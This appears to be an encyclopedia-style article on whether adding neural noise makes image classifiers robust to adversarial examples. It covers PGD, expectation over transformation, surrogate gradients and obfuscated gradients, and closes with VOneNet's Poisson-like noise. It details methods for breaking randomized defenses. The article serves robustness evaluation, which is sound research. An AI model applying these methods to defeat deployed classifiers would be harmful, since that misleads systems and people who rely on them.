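# Neural Noise as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples: Real Robustness or Obfuscated Gradients

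## Noise in neurons and the doubt about noisy defenses

Neural noise is random variation that researchers add to the activity inside an artificial neural network to make it harder to fool with adversarial examples. The idea comes from biology, where a neuron in visual cortex responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, yet animals rarely fall for the tiny, deliberate image changes that defeat ordinary networks. Adding noise often makes networks do much better under attack, but researchers dispute whether this shows real robustness. Standard attacks follow the gradient of the network's error, and noise makes that gradient random, so a noisy network may score well because it is robust or because the attack missed image changes that would fool it.

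### Adversarial examples and how researchers measure robustness

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the small change to an image that most raised a network's prediction error. The changed images looked the same to a person, but the network misclassified them. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

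An adversarial example is an input that is very close to a natural one but that the network gets wrong. Evaluators define "close" by choosing a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. For images they usually choose the L∞ norm, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of each color channel.

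Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why changes this small can matter. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who raises each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because it mostly cancels out. If the weights have equal magnitude, the typical shift is εm√n, about 55 times smaller for such an image.

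The same reasoning led to a one-step attack: compute the gradient of the loss (a measure of the network's error) with respect to the input, and move each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right).$$

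Here $x^t$ is the image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. S is the set of changes that the budget allows, and the projection Π brings the image back inside the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five images, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget for each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their networks were deterministic, so every gradient was exact.

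Clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it classifies correctly after a stated attack, and it is only an upper limit on true robustness. True robustness depends on the worst change within the budget, which is usually intractable to compute, so evaluators report the worst change their attack found. A better attack may lower the figure. For this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, put little weight on standard attacks with default settings and ask instead for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defense being tested.

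Carlini and colleagues also set out what the attacker should know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights. If the network is noisy, the attacker also knows the distribution of the noise, but not the values drawn at test time. Carlini and colleagues accept this as fair because the network draws new values each time and nobody can extract them by querying it. They would not accept hiding a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker could recover it by subtraction.

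The usual baseline is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training against whatever the attack finds. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under PGD in 2017. Ten networks that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from the public leaderboard RobustBench range from 43.21% to 70.69% at a budget of 8/255. This training lowers accuracy on unmodified images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 82–94% on such images for robust CIFAR-10 networks, against 99.44% for an undefended reference network, and a substantial gap remains when the robust and undefended networks share an architecture. Noise would be an attractive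 alternative if it gave comparable robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy on unmodified images.

### Trial-to-trial variability in cortex

The biological basis for the idea comes from recordings such as those in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* (Carandini, 2004). One neuron, in the primary visual cortex of a cat, fired at very different rates when the same moving stripes were shown repeatedly. The variance across trials was roughly proportional to the mean response. In a Poisson process, where events occur independently at a given rate, the variance of the count equals the mean, so a neuron that fires 4 spikes on average would have a standard deviation of 2, and one that fires 100 would have a standard deviation of 10. Spike counts in visual cortex roughly follow this rule, so their variability is called "Poisson-like". For the same reason,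 researchers give each unit of an artificial network noise whose variance equals its mean response.

Carandini traced the variability to the threshold at which a neuron fires. The voltage inside the cell changed little from trial to trial, but many stimuli bring it only just to the threshold, where a small fluctuation determines whether the neuron fires many spikes or hardly any. He left open what an animal might gain from this variability.

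The Poisson rule is an approximation, and its accuracy varies across the brain. In *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability*, Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025) separated changes in a neuron's underlying firing rate from the irregularity of its spikes. On a scale where a Poisson process scores 1, the irregularity in monkeys averaged 1.22 in the visual area V4, 0.68 in the lateral intraparietal area (an association area) and 0.51 in premotor cortex.

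Neuroscientists disagree about whether any of this variability is useful. *Noise in Cognition* describes a common view that it is an unavoidable side effect of noisy hardware and that less of it would be better. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons*, argue that Poisson-like spiking lets cortical circuits draw random samples from a probability distribution over possible stimuli, so that the brain can represent its uncertainty. Ressmeyer, Rowley and colleagues (2026), in *Active sensing explains cortical variability and improves visual information*, doubt that most of the variation in firing rates is noise. They precisely tracked the eyes of awake marmosets and found that small movements during fixation accounted for most of the differences in firing rate between showings of the same image, and for nearly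 all of the variability shared between neurons. If this holds more widely, independent random noise in an artificial network imitates only part of what happens in visual cortex. It could still be a good defense, though with less support from biology.

### Where and when noise enters an artificial network

*Faults That Fortify* (2026) sorts randomized defenses by where they add randomness. A defense can disturb the input, for instance by resizing or padding each image at random, or it can disturb the weights. It can also add noise to the activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. This is the closest analogue of a variable firing rate. VOneNet, whose first stage imitates primary visual cortex, adds Poisson-like noise to its activations. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues add noise at one chosen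 layer and then retrain the layers after it.

The effect of noise also depends on when it is added. Noise during training can change what the network learns, while noise at test time changes both the network's answer and any gradient that the attacker computes. VOneNet has both. *Faults That Fortify* uses only training noise. It trains the network on a graphics processor at reduced voltage, where the hardware itself introduces random errors, and the finished network classifies deterministically. *DIGN* (2026) relies on test-time noise instead. It freezes an existing network's weights and learns noise for the internal activations, so that the gradients from separate noise draws diverge.

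### Gradient obfuscation

Critics of noisy defenses worry about divergent gradients. A defense obfuscates gradients when it leaves attacks without a useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist inside the budget. The network is then as fragile as before, but the usual attacks no longer find its weak spots. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of this defect.

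Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains an operation that has no derivative. The thermometer encoding defense turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Its developers measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth function for the encoding when they computed the gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

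Exploding or vanishing gradients occur in very long computations, where the derivative grows or shrinks at each step until it is useless. PixelDefend cleaned each image with a generative model before classifying it. Its accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46% to 9% at the same perturbation budget.

Noisy networks produce the form of obfuscated gradients called stochastic gradients. A gradient computed from a single draw of the noise describes the network only for that draw. One defense randomly resized and padded photographs from ImageNet. Under its developers' strongest attack, it still correctly classified 32.8% of the images that the undisturbed network got right. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0.0% with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws. They did so even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified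 the image ten times out of ten.

All of these cases come from their survey of nine defenses at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Each paper claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two held up, and both were forms of adversarial training.

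The survey also listed five warning signs of obfuscation:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to gradients succeed more often than attacks with it.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that these five signs might miss some cases, but later researchers began treating the absence of all five as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) presents a counterexample. A noisy defense that shows none of the signs may still score well only because the attack was weak.

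### Three explanations for a high score

Suppose a noisy network keeps 40% robust accuracy under PGD, while the same architecture without noise keeps none. At least three things could explain the difference, and they can act together.

The attacker may have estimated the gradient badly. In that case, adversarial examples are still just as common, and robust accuracy should keep falling as the attacker averages the gradient over more noise draws, takes it from a noise-free substitute, or uses attacks that need no gradient.

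Test-time noise may also blur small perturbations, even for an attacker with a perfect gradient. Under noise, a clean image produces a cloud of possible activations, one for each draw. If the attacked image's cloud overlaps with it, the later layers have difficulty telling the two images apart. The noise must be fairly large to hide the combined effect of small changes to every pixel. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, tested for this overlap by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of attacked and clean versions of the same image. The classifier did worse when the attack was weaker and when the noise was stronger, as expected if noise blurs perturbations. But stronger noise also made the activations of different classes overlap more, which lowered clean accuracy. This kind of robustness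 should persist however many noise draws the attacker averages over, and disappear when the experimenter turns off the noise at test time.

Training with noise may instead have produced sturdier weights, because the network had to learn features that survive the disturbance. This robustness should remain when the noise is turned off at test time and the gradient is exact again. An older experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues gives reason for doubt. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits with random noise on every pixel, as large as the attacker's budget. Their one-step attack then caused errors on 86.2% or 90.4% of images, depending on the distribution of the noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. They attributed the failure to the noise averaging to zero, so that it barely changes a unit's sum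 and the network seldom sees hard examples during training. However, they added the noise to pixels and kept it within the attacker's budget, and larger noise on activations might do more.

An experimenter can separate the three by switching training noise and test-time noise on and off independently. The experimenter first compares a network trained with noise to one trained without it, testing both with the noise off. Any gain in robustness comes from the weights. The experimenter then turns on the test-time noise and keeps strengthening the attack. Any additional gain that disappears as the attack gets stronger came from bad gradient estimates, and what remains is probably due to blurring.

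Dapello and colleagues made this comparison on a network that recognizes spoken words. Adding noise only during training raised robust accuracy significantly, and adding it at test time as well raised it further against an attack that averaged eight gradients at each step. They concluded that masked gradients could not trivially explain the improvement. That seems right for the improvement that remained with the noise off. But training could in principle also produce weights whose exact gradients are misleading, so the noise-free network needs to be tested with a strong attack too. The additional gain from test-time noise is less certain, because its size depends on whether eight draws were enough. The same doubt applies to *DIGN*, whose weights stay frozen and so cannot have become more robust.

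## How an attacker averages over noise, and what averaging leaves

Whether eight draws are enough depends on how much the gradient changes from one draw to the next. An attacker facing a noisy network wants to raise the expected loss, which is the loss averaged over every value the noise could take. Write z for the noise, q(z) for its distribution and f(x, z) for the network's output on image x under that noise. The expected loss is

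$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[L(f(x,z),y)\big] = \int q(z)\,L(f(x,z),y)\,dz.$$

If q does not depend on the image, and the loss changes smoothly with x, the derivative can move inside the integral:

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x,z),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(x,z_i),y).$$

The gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient, so an attacker can estimate it without bias by averaging the gradients from k noise draws. The error shrinks as 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

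Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this method, expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make physical objects that would fool a classifier from any angle. They averaged over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. The classifier labeled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a noisy network, the attacker averages over the network's own noise instead.

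PGD with averaging works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting image within the budget.
2. Draw k fresh values of the noise.
3. For each value, run the network, compute the loss and backpropagate it to the pixels.
4. Average the k gradients and take the sign of each component.
5. Move every pixel by α in that direction, then clip the image to the budget and to valid pixel values.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until T steps are complete.
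7. Restart from R different starting images and keep the result with the highest estimated loss.
8. Classify that image with new noise.

An attack that averages k noise draws at each of T steps, with R restarts, needs k × T × R gradients per image. With 20 draws, 100 steps and 5 restarts, that is 10,000 gradients, so evaluators have a strong incentive to keep k small. They also need fresh draws at each step. The original evaluation of the resizing-and-padding defense used an attack with a small, fixed set of random patterns, and Athalye and colleagues found that the attack overfitted to that set.

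### Noise that depends on the image

The derivation assumed that the image does not affect the distribution of the noise. Poisson-like noise breaks this assumption, because its variance equals the unit's mean response, and the mean response depends on the image. The reparameterization trick solves the problem by separating the random part from the part that depends on the image. The network draws ξ from a standard normal distribution and computes the noisy activation as

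$$a = \mu(x) + \sqrt{\mu(x)}\,\xi, \qquad \frac{da}{d\mu} = 1 + \frac{\xi}{2\sqrt{\mu}}.$$

The distribution of ξ is now fixed, and the gradient passes through μ in both places. For a unit with a mean response of 4, a draw of ξ = 1 gives an activation of 6 and a slope of 1.25, while ξ = −1 gives an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.75. The slopes average to 1. For a nearly silent unit with a mean of 0.01, the same draws give slopes of 6 and −4, so nearly silent units can add a lot of noise to the gradient.

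True Poisson noise is harder to handle because spike counts are whole numbers. If the underlying randomness stays fixed and the firing rate rises slightly, the count usually stays the same and occasionally jumps by one, so its derivative with respect to the rate is zero almost everywhere. Averaging this derivative over many draws still gives zero, even though the expected count rises exactly as fast as the rate. Because of the jumps, the average of the derivatives does not equal the derivative of the average.

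One remedy is the score-function estimator, which multiplies the loss on each draw by the derivative of that draw's log-probability. It is unbiased but very noisy. Another remedy is to smooth out the jumps. *Poisson Variational Autoencoder* (2024) presents a generative model that draws random waiting times between spikes and counts the spikes that arrive within one unit of time. A sigmoid softens the cutoff, so a spike that arrives slightly late still counts as a fraction of a spike. A temperature controls the softness, and at zero temperature the counts are exactly Poisson. *ESVAE* (2023) describes a related model that keeps its all-or-nothing spikes but uses a finite slope near the firing threshold when it computes gradients.

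*A hitchhiker's guide to Poisson gradient estimation* (Ibrahim, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimators on a model simple enough to have an exact gradient. The average gradient from the sigmoid version had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact one, compared with about 0.35 for the score-function estimator. Yet at a rate of 100 and the highest temperature tested, the sigmoid version had less than 20% of the variance of true Poisson noise. These experiments concerned training, but an attacker needs the same derivatives, and the result suggests that a substitute can supply good gradients without reproducing the noise accurately.

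### How many draws an attack needs

Suppose one component of the gradient has a true value of 0.02, and the noise gives it a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise is normally distributed, the average of k draws has the correct sign with probability

$$p = \Phi\left(\sqrt{k}\,\frac{0.02}{0.1}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let PGD take 64 steps of ε/32, and assume that the true gradient stays constant. Each step moves the pixel by ε/32 in the right direction with probability p and in the wrong direction otherwise, so the expected movement before clipping is 2ε(2p − 1).

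| Gradient samples (k) | Probability of the correct sign | Expected movement before clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.32ε |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.95ε |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.9ε |

With one draw per step, the pixel sometimes moves the wrong way, but after 64 steps its net movement is in the correct direction almost nine times in ten. If the attacker takes 640 single-draw steps, which take as much computation as 64 steps with ten draws each, the pixel reaches the edge of the budget and then stays, on average, within a tenth of ε of it. Many small steps therefore average the noise too, which helps explain why plain PGD often suffices.

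*Adv-BNN* (2018) relies on this reasoning. It combines adversarial training with a Bayesian neural network, which draws its weights from learned distributions each time it classifies an image. It tests this defense with an attack that uses one fresh draw of the weights per step, and justifies the attack as stochastic gradient ascent on the expected loss.

*Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (Zimmermann, 2019) showed that the attack was too weak. The tests used STL-10, another dataset of small photographs, with a budget of 0.07 (about 18/255). After 150 single-draw steps, the Bayesian network had 21.1% robust accuracy, compared with 10.8% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Taking more steps did not strengthen the single-draw attack, but averaging the gradient over several draws at each step reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy to 8.6%, eliminating its advantage.

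The worked example leaves out at least two possible causes of this. The true gradient changes as the attack alters the image, so the attack may never recover from early steps in poor directions. The noise in a gradient may also be skewed. Suppose a component is +1 in 10% of draws and −0.05 in the rest. Its mean is positive, but 90% of steps based on a single draw move the pixel the wrong way, and more steps push it further. An average of ten draws has the correct sign about 65% of the time, and an average of 100 about 98%.

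The number of draws can matter a great deal at the usual perturbation budgets. *DRIFT* (2025) reports attacks on a randomized defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points at a budget of 1/255, but by about 19 points at budgets between 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered it by 6.34 points. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so true robust accuracy is probably lower than the 20-draw figure.

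### Average loss and the loss of the average

Many noisy defenses average the outputs of several passes before choosing a class. The attacker should then raise the loss of the average output, not the average loss. Suppose a pass gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on half of the noise draws and 0.1 on the other half. The average probability is 0.5, and its loss, −log 0.5, is 0.69. The losses on the two kinds of draw are 0.11 and 2.30, so the average loss is 1.20.

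The gradients differ as well. The derivative of −log p is −∇p/p, so averaging the loss gives ∇p nine times as much weight for a draw with p = 0.1 as for a draw with p = 0.9, while averaging the outputs gives both equal weight. An attack on the average loss therefore concentrates on draws where the network is already wrong.

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that combine predictions over many noisy copies of an image. Their attack averaged the outputs before taking the logarithm. They called the distinction between this and averaging the loss crucial in practice, because earlier attacks that used the average loss had been ineffective. With finitely many draws, the resulting gradient is slightly biased, but it converges to the right one as the number of draws grows, and going beyond 128 draws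 brought little improvement. They also derived an unbiased estimator that needs no gradients from the network, but it made a weak attack, probably because its variance was too high.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, also linked stronger attacks to gradients with lower variance. The defense they attacked applied a random series of transformations to each image. They averaged the network's raw class scores and used a linear loss, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a standard EOT attack left the defense with 70.79% accuracy, and their attack left it with 6.34%. The loss accounted for only part of the difference, because they also changed how gradients passed through the network and used a better optimizer. Without the optimizer's momentum,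 their attack left 51%. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller, with 33.83% accuracy under the standard attack and 29.91% under theirs. A defense that withstands a standard EOT attack may therefore still fail against one with a better loss and optimizer.

### Surrogate gradients

Athalye and colleagues used backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) when they substituted a smooth function for thermometer encoding. The attacker runs the real operation to compute the output and uses the substitute only to compute the gradient. If a defense rounds each pixel value, for example, the attacker computes the loss from the rounded image but backpropagates as if rounding had returned its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes was far less effective or did not work at all. Because each gradient is slightly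 wrong, BPDA often needs more steps. If the operation is also random, the attacker averages BPDA gradients over many draws.

A poor substitute weakens the attack, so the attacker should replace as little of the network as possible. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defense that randomly drops pixels and then reconstructs the image. The defense's developers replaced both operations with the identity function in the backward pass, but only the reconstruction needed a substitute, because dropping pixels has an exact derivative.

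Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much the choice of gradient can matter by attacking a version of the BaRT defense that used only differentiable image transformations. Attacking with the exact gradient reduced the defense's accuracy to 26.06%. Treating every transformation as the identity reduced it to 41.25%, and using small networks trained to imitate the transformations reduced it only to 65.28%. An evaluator who had tried only the imitating networks would have greatly overestimated the defense's robustness.

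An attacker can use a surrogate, such as the same network with its activation noise turned off. The surrogate's gradient has no sampling error. If the noise is small and averages to zero, this gradient is close to the expected gradient of the noisy network, with an error roughly proportional to the noise variance. One noise-free gradient may then be better than an average of ten noisy ones. If the noise is large, the noise-free gradient may point in quite a different direction from the expected gradient, so a careful evaluator tries both the noise-free gradient and an average of noisy ones.

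### What remains after averaging

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, asked when a noisy prediction resists an attack that was computed with different noise. Call the attacker's set of draws A and the set used for classification I. The attack produces a change δᴬ. For each wrong class c, let m be the margin on the original image, meaning the correct class's score minus the score of c, averaged over the draws in I. If the scores are linear functions of the image, and both sets of draws classify the original image correctly, the prediction stays correct if and only if every wrong class satisfies

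$$\frac{m}{\lVert\nabla m\rVert_2\,\cos\alpha} > \lVert\delta^{A}\rVert_2 \quad\text{or}\quad \cos\alpha \le 0.$$

α is the angle between the attack and the direction that reduces this margin fastest. The left side of the first inequality is the distance to the decision boundary along the attack direction. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, that distance is 0.5 when α is 0° and 1.0 when α is 60°, so a change of length 0.8 succeeds only in the first case.

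For curved but smooth scores, Däubener and Fischer proved that the prediction is safe if

$$\frac{m}{\lVert\nabla m\rVert_2\,\cos\alpha + \frac{L}{2}\lVert\delta^{A}\rVert_2} > \lVert\delta^{A}\rVert_2$$

for every wrong class, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. A prediction is also safe against any class for which the denominator is zero or negative. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it was loose in their experiments. The linear condition predicted accuracy well for small perturbations.

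The theorem explains that more draws make an attack stronger because they reduce the variance of the attacker's direction, and therefore the angle. Suppose that every component of the gradient has noise five times its true value, as in the earlier example. If attacker and network each use one draw, the typical angle is about 88°, and the attack is almost useless. If the attacker uses 100 draws, the angle falls to 80°. Unlimited draws only reduce it to 79°, because the network still classifies with a draw that the attacker cannot know. Däubener and Fischer concluded that more samples can reduce the advantage of noise but never remove it.

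The angle alone overstates that remaining advantage, because the noise that tilts the network's gradient also lengthens it, in this example to about five times the length of the average gradient. The attack's effect depends on the length multiplied by the cosine of the angle. With unlimited attack draws, this product averages exactly the length of the average gradient, as if the attacker had aimed perfectly at a noise-free network with that gradient. Däubener and Fischer used the same cancellation to explain why averaging more passes during classification barely affects robustness. One of their CIFAR-10 networks kept 47.18% robust accuracy with one pass and 47.02% with 100.

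In the linear case, the randomness that remains after averaging scatters individual predictions but does not weaken the attack on average. The network still classifies some attacked images correctly, but only by luck. Lasting protection requires the average gradient to be small compared with the margin. Noise could achieve this by blurring small perturbations or by changing what the network learns.

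### One pass, an averaged prediction or repeated tries

A noisy network can give different answers to the same image, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator scores those answers. Suppose the network classifies an attacked image correctly on 80% of passes. Its expected accuracy on a single pass is then 80%, while a majority vote over many passes is almost certain to be right. If the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs only one error, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If the attack counts as successful only when all ten passes are wrong, it almost never succeeds.

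*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for judging an attack by the model's average prediction over noise draws, since a defender would use that average. Evaluators often judged an attack with the same 10 to 30 draws they used to compute it, so a few unlucky draws could make an image near the decision boundary count as broken. On this view, evaluators should use enough draws to estimate the average reliably before they count an attack as successful.

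*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) focuses on repeated tries. If a network is right with probability p on each pass, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. A deterministic network gives the same answer every time, so repetition doesn't help the attacker. The loss of accuracy depends on how the errors are spread across images. A network that is right 80% of the time on every image falls to 11% after ten tries, while one that is always right on 80% of images and always wrong on the rest stays at 80%. Averaging many passes brings a noisy network closer to the second case, but Lucas and colleagues still found some loss in a defense that took a majority vote over 100 noisy copies.

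Lucas and colleagues also made three randomized defenses deterministic by reusing the same noise for every prediction, and then attacked both versions. Two were about equally robust either way. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model. It kept 88% accuracy in its random form, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with a single pattern. They concluded that most of its robustness came from the deterministic cleaning step. The 21-point drop is harder to interpret, because fixing the noise also gave the attacker a more consistent gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar test for any randomized defense, in which the evaluator first fixes the noise and checks that the attack succeeds, then gradually restores the randomness. If the attack fails even with fixed noise, the attack itself probably contains a mistake.

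### Why passing the five warning signs proves little

The five warning signs of obfuscated gradients are all results that a working attack should not produce. For example, an attacker who knows the gradient should not do worse than one who doesn't, because the first can use any method available to the second. A larger perturbation budget should not lower the attack's success rate either, because it allows every change that a smaller one does.

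But noise can weaken an attack without producing any of the five signs. In the worked example, a gradient computed from a single noise draw moves the pixel the right way 58% of the time. An attack that uses this gradient can beat random search, improve with more steps and do better with a larger budget, yet fall well short of the best attack.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* demonstrates this with parametric noise injection, which combines adversarial training with noise of a learned strength on a network's weights or activations. The defense showed none of the checklist's five signs of gradient obfuscation. In one comparison on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and the version with noise on its weights kept 60.60%. When the attack averaged over 25 draws of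 the noise, the noisy version fell to 44.50%, below the network without noise, though its clean accuracy was higher, at 82.02% against 78.12%. The paper recommends adding an EOT attack to the checklist but warns that this may not catch every case.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) tests another noisy defense more thoroughly. An EOT attack was no stronger than plain PGD, and accuracy held up against 1,000 steps and ten restarts. These tests are better evidence than the checklist alone, but Sitawarin and colleagues showed that EOT with a standard loss can miss many adversarial examples.

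Such results are still uncertain, including those for a recent brain-inspired network. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of coupled oscillators that starts from a random state each time it classifies an image. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86.81% on clean images and 76.63% under the "rand" version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and 20 draws per step. Robust accuracy fell steadily as PGD took more steps, and an attack that used no gradients was weaker than AutoAttack, as expected.

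But adversarial images made on an ordinary network, without knowledge of the oscillators, reduced accuracy to 70.59%. This attack was more effective than the white-box attack despite using less information, which is one of the five signs of obfuscated gradients. Habibi and colleagues acknowledged that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further. The choice of AutoAttack may be part of the problem. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran its "rand" version on their transformation defense, accuracy on Imagenette was 88.62%, almost the same as the 89.04% without an attack, but their own attack reduced it to 6.34%. They attributed AutoAttack's weakness partly to its stopping at the first misclassification, which on a noisy network may be due to chance.

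## VOneNet: Poisson-like noise in a model of primary visual cortex

VOneNet is an image classifier whose first stage is a fixed, noisy model of primary visual cortex (V1). In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 convolutional networks (CNNs, a standard type of image classifier) with recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys. Networks whose activations better predicted the neurons' responses also kept more accuracy under weak white-box attacks, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. This led the researchers to try building a model of V1 into a network.

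The VOneNets were much more robust than the networks they were built from, but their resemblance to V1 does not fully explain why. VOneNets with and without noise predict the recorded V1 responses about equally well, yet the noisy ones withstand attacks far better. The effect of the noise therefore needs a separate explanation, starting with how strong the noise is.

### A fixed model of V1

The model of V1, called the VOneBlock, replaces the first layers of an ordinary network. The main experiments use ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, and call the resulting network VOneResNet50. The VOneBlock begins with Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade toward the edges. Each filter responds most strongly to stripes of one orientation and width. Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' orientations, stripe widths and sizes at random from distributions measured in primate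 V1 and kept them fixed during training, whereas an ordinary network learns its first filters.

The filter outputs then pass through two kinds of unit, 256 channels of each. Simple cells set negative outputs to zero. Complex cells combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

$$C = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(c_{\phi}^2 + c_{\phi+\pi/2}^2\right)}.$$

Here $c_{\phi}$ is the output of a filter whose stripes have phase φ. If the stripes in the image shift slightly, one term rises as the other falls, so a complex cell's response depends little on the stripes' exact position.

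The VOneBlock adds noise to the responses of its simple and complex cells. A trained layer then compresses the 512 channels to the 64 that the remaining ResNet50 layers take as input, and those layers learn to classify ImageNet photographs in the usual way. Training uses no adversarial examples, and the noise stays on during training and testing.

### Noise scaled to recorded spike counts

For a unit with response $R_{ns}$ before the noise, the VOneBlock draws the noisy response from

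$$R_s \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu = R_{ns},\ \sigma^2 = R_{ns}\right).$$

VOneNet adds independent Gaussian noise to each unit, with variance equal to that unit's mean activation. Dapello and colleagues avoided true Poisson noise because its whole-number counts would have broken the attacker's gradients and given a false impression of robustness. With Gaussian noise, the reparameterization trick keeps the gradients intact.

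When the variance of the noise equals the mean response, the strength of the noise relative to the response depends on the scale of the responses. Rescaling a response from 100 to 1, for example, would raise the noise's standard deviation from a tenth of the response to its full size. The VOneBlock therefore rescales its activations before adding noise, so that their average matches the average spike count of recorded V1 neurons. It then reverses the rescaling to keep the activations in a range suitable for training.

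Spike counts depend on the length of the counting window. Dapello and colleagues used a 25-millisecond window, in which the neurons fired an average of 0.324 spikes in response to a stimulus and 0.073 spontaneously. A mean of 0.324 gives a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, so a typical unit's noise is about 1.8 times as large as its response. In a 200-millisecond window, the mean would be 1.38 and the standard deviation 1.17, slightly smaller than the response.

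At such low counts, the Gaussian has the mean and variance of a Poisson distribution but a very different shape. A Poisson neuron with a mean of 0.324 fires no spikes in 72% of windows and one spike in 23%. The corresponding Gaussian unit can also take any value between zero and one, and its "spike count" is negative on 28% of draws.

The noise also strongly affects the gradients. The slope of the noisy activation with respect to its mean is negative on about 13% of draws for a unit with a mean of 0.324, and on about 29% for a unit at the spontaneous level of 0.073. A single backward pass therefore gives the attacker gradients with the wrong sign at many of the units.

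The network can still recognize images because it has so many units. The VOneBlock outputs 512 channels of 56 × 56 responses, about 1.6 million in all. If a later layer averages 100 units with a mean of 0.324 each, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.057, less than a fifth of the mean. This averaging also limits how well the noise can hide an attack's coordinated changes.

### The attacks and their budgets

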